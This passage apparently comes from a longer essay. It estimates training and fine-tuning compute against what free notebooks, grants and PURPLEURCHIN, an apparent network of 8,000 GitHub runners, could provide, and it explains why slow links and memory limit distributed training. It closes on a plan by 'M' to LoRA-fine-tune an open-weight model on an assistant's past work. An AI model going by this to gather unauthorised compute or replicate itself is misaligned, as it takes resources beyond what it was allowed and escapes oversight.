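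A startup could easily afford that. A person with a free notebook might manage it too, but if the notebook's older GPU is a twentieth as fast, training would take about 1,670 hours, or nearly 13 months at 130 hours a month. The program would also have to save its progress regularly, because the notebook service can end a session before training finishes.

Training a large model that uses 32 billion parameters per token on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, or 2 million GPU-hours. That would cost $8 million, equal to 80 startup grants of $100,000. The most capable models probably need much more compute, and the $8 million excludes failed runs, experiments and staff.

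PURPLEURCHIN's 8,000 runners provide little compute by comparison. Each has two processor cores, and a core might sustain 50 billion operations a second. All 16,000 cores together would manage 8 × 10^14 operations a second, about as much as two modern GPUs. At that rate, the large model would take more than 110 years to train.

The dollar value of this computing therefore depends heavily on how it is measured. A customer would pay GitHub about $69,000 a day for it. Two GPUs that could do the same training arithmetic would cost $192 a day. It was worth about $115 a day for mining, at Sysdig's two cents per account.

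Even the comparison with two GPUs overstates what the runners can do, because it assumes that they can work together without delay. When a model is trained on many machines, each machine usually has its own copy of the model and processes different text, and the machines have to combine their updates after every step. For a model with 1 billion parameters at 16 bits, each exchange involves about 2 GB. Sending that much data takes 16 seconds over a connection of one gigabit per second, compared with a few milliseconds inside a GPU server.

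Methods that exchange updates much less often make training over slow connections more practical, but they don't remove the memory limit. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, because the machine has to hold several extra numbers for each parameter. A standard GitHub runner could train only a very small model.

Adapting an existing model takes much less compute than training one from scratch. In the last phase of his plan, M would use a method called LoRA to fine-tune an open-weight model on records of his assistant's earlier work. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, often less than 1% of the total. For a model with a few billion parameters, this can take a few hours on a single GPU, which someone with one account and no payment card can get through a free notebook.
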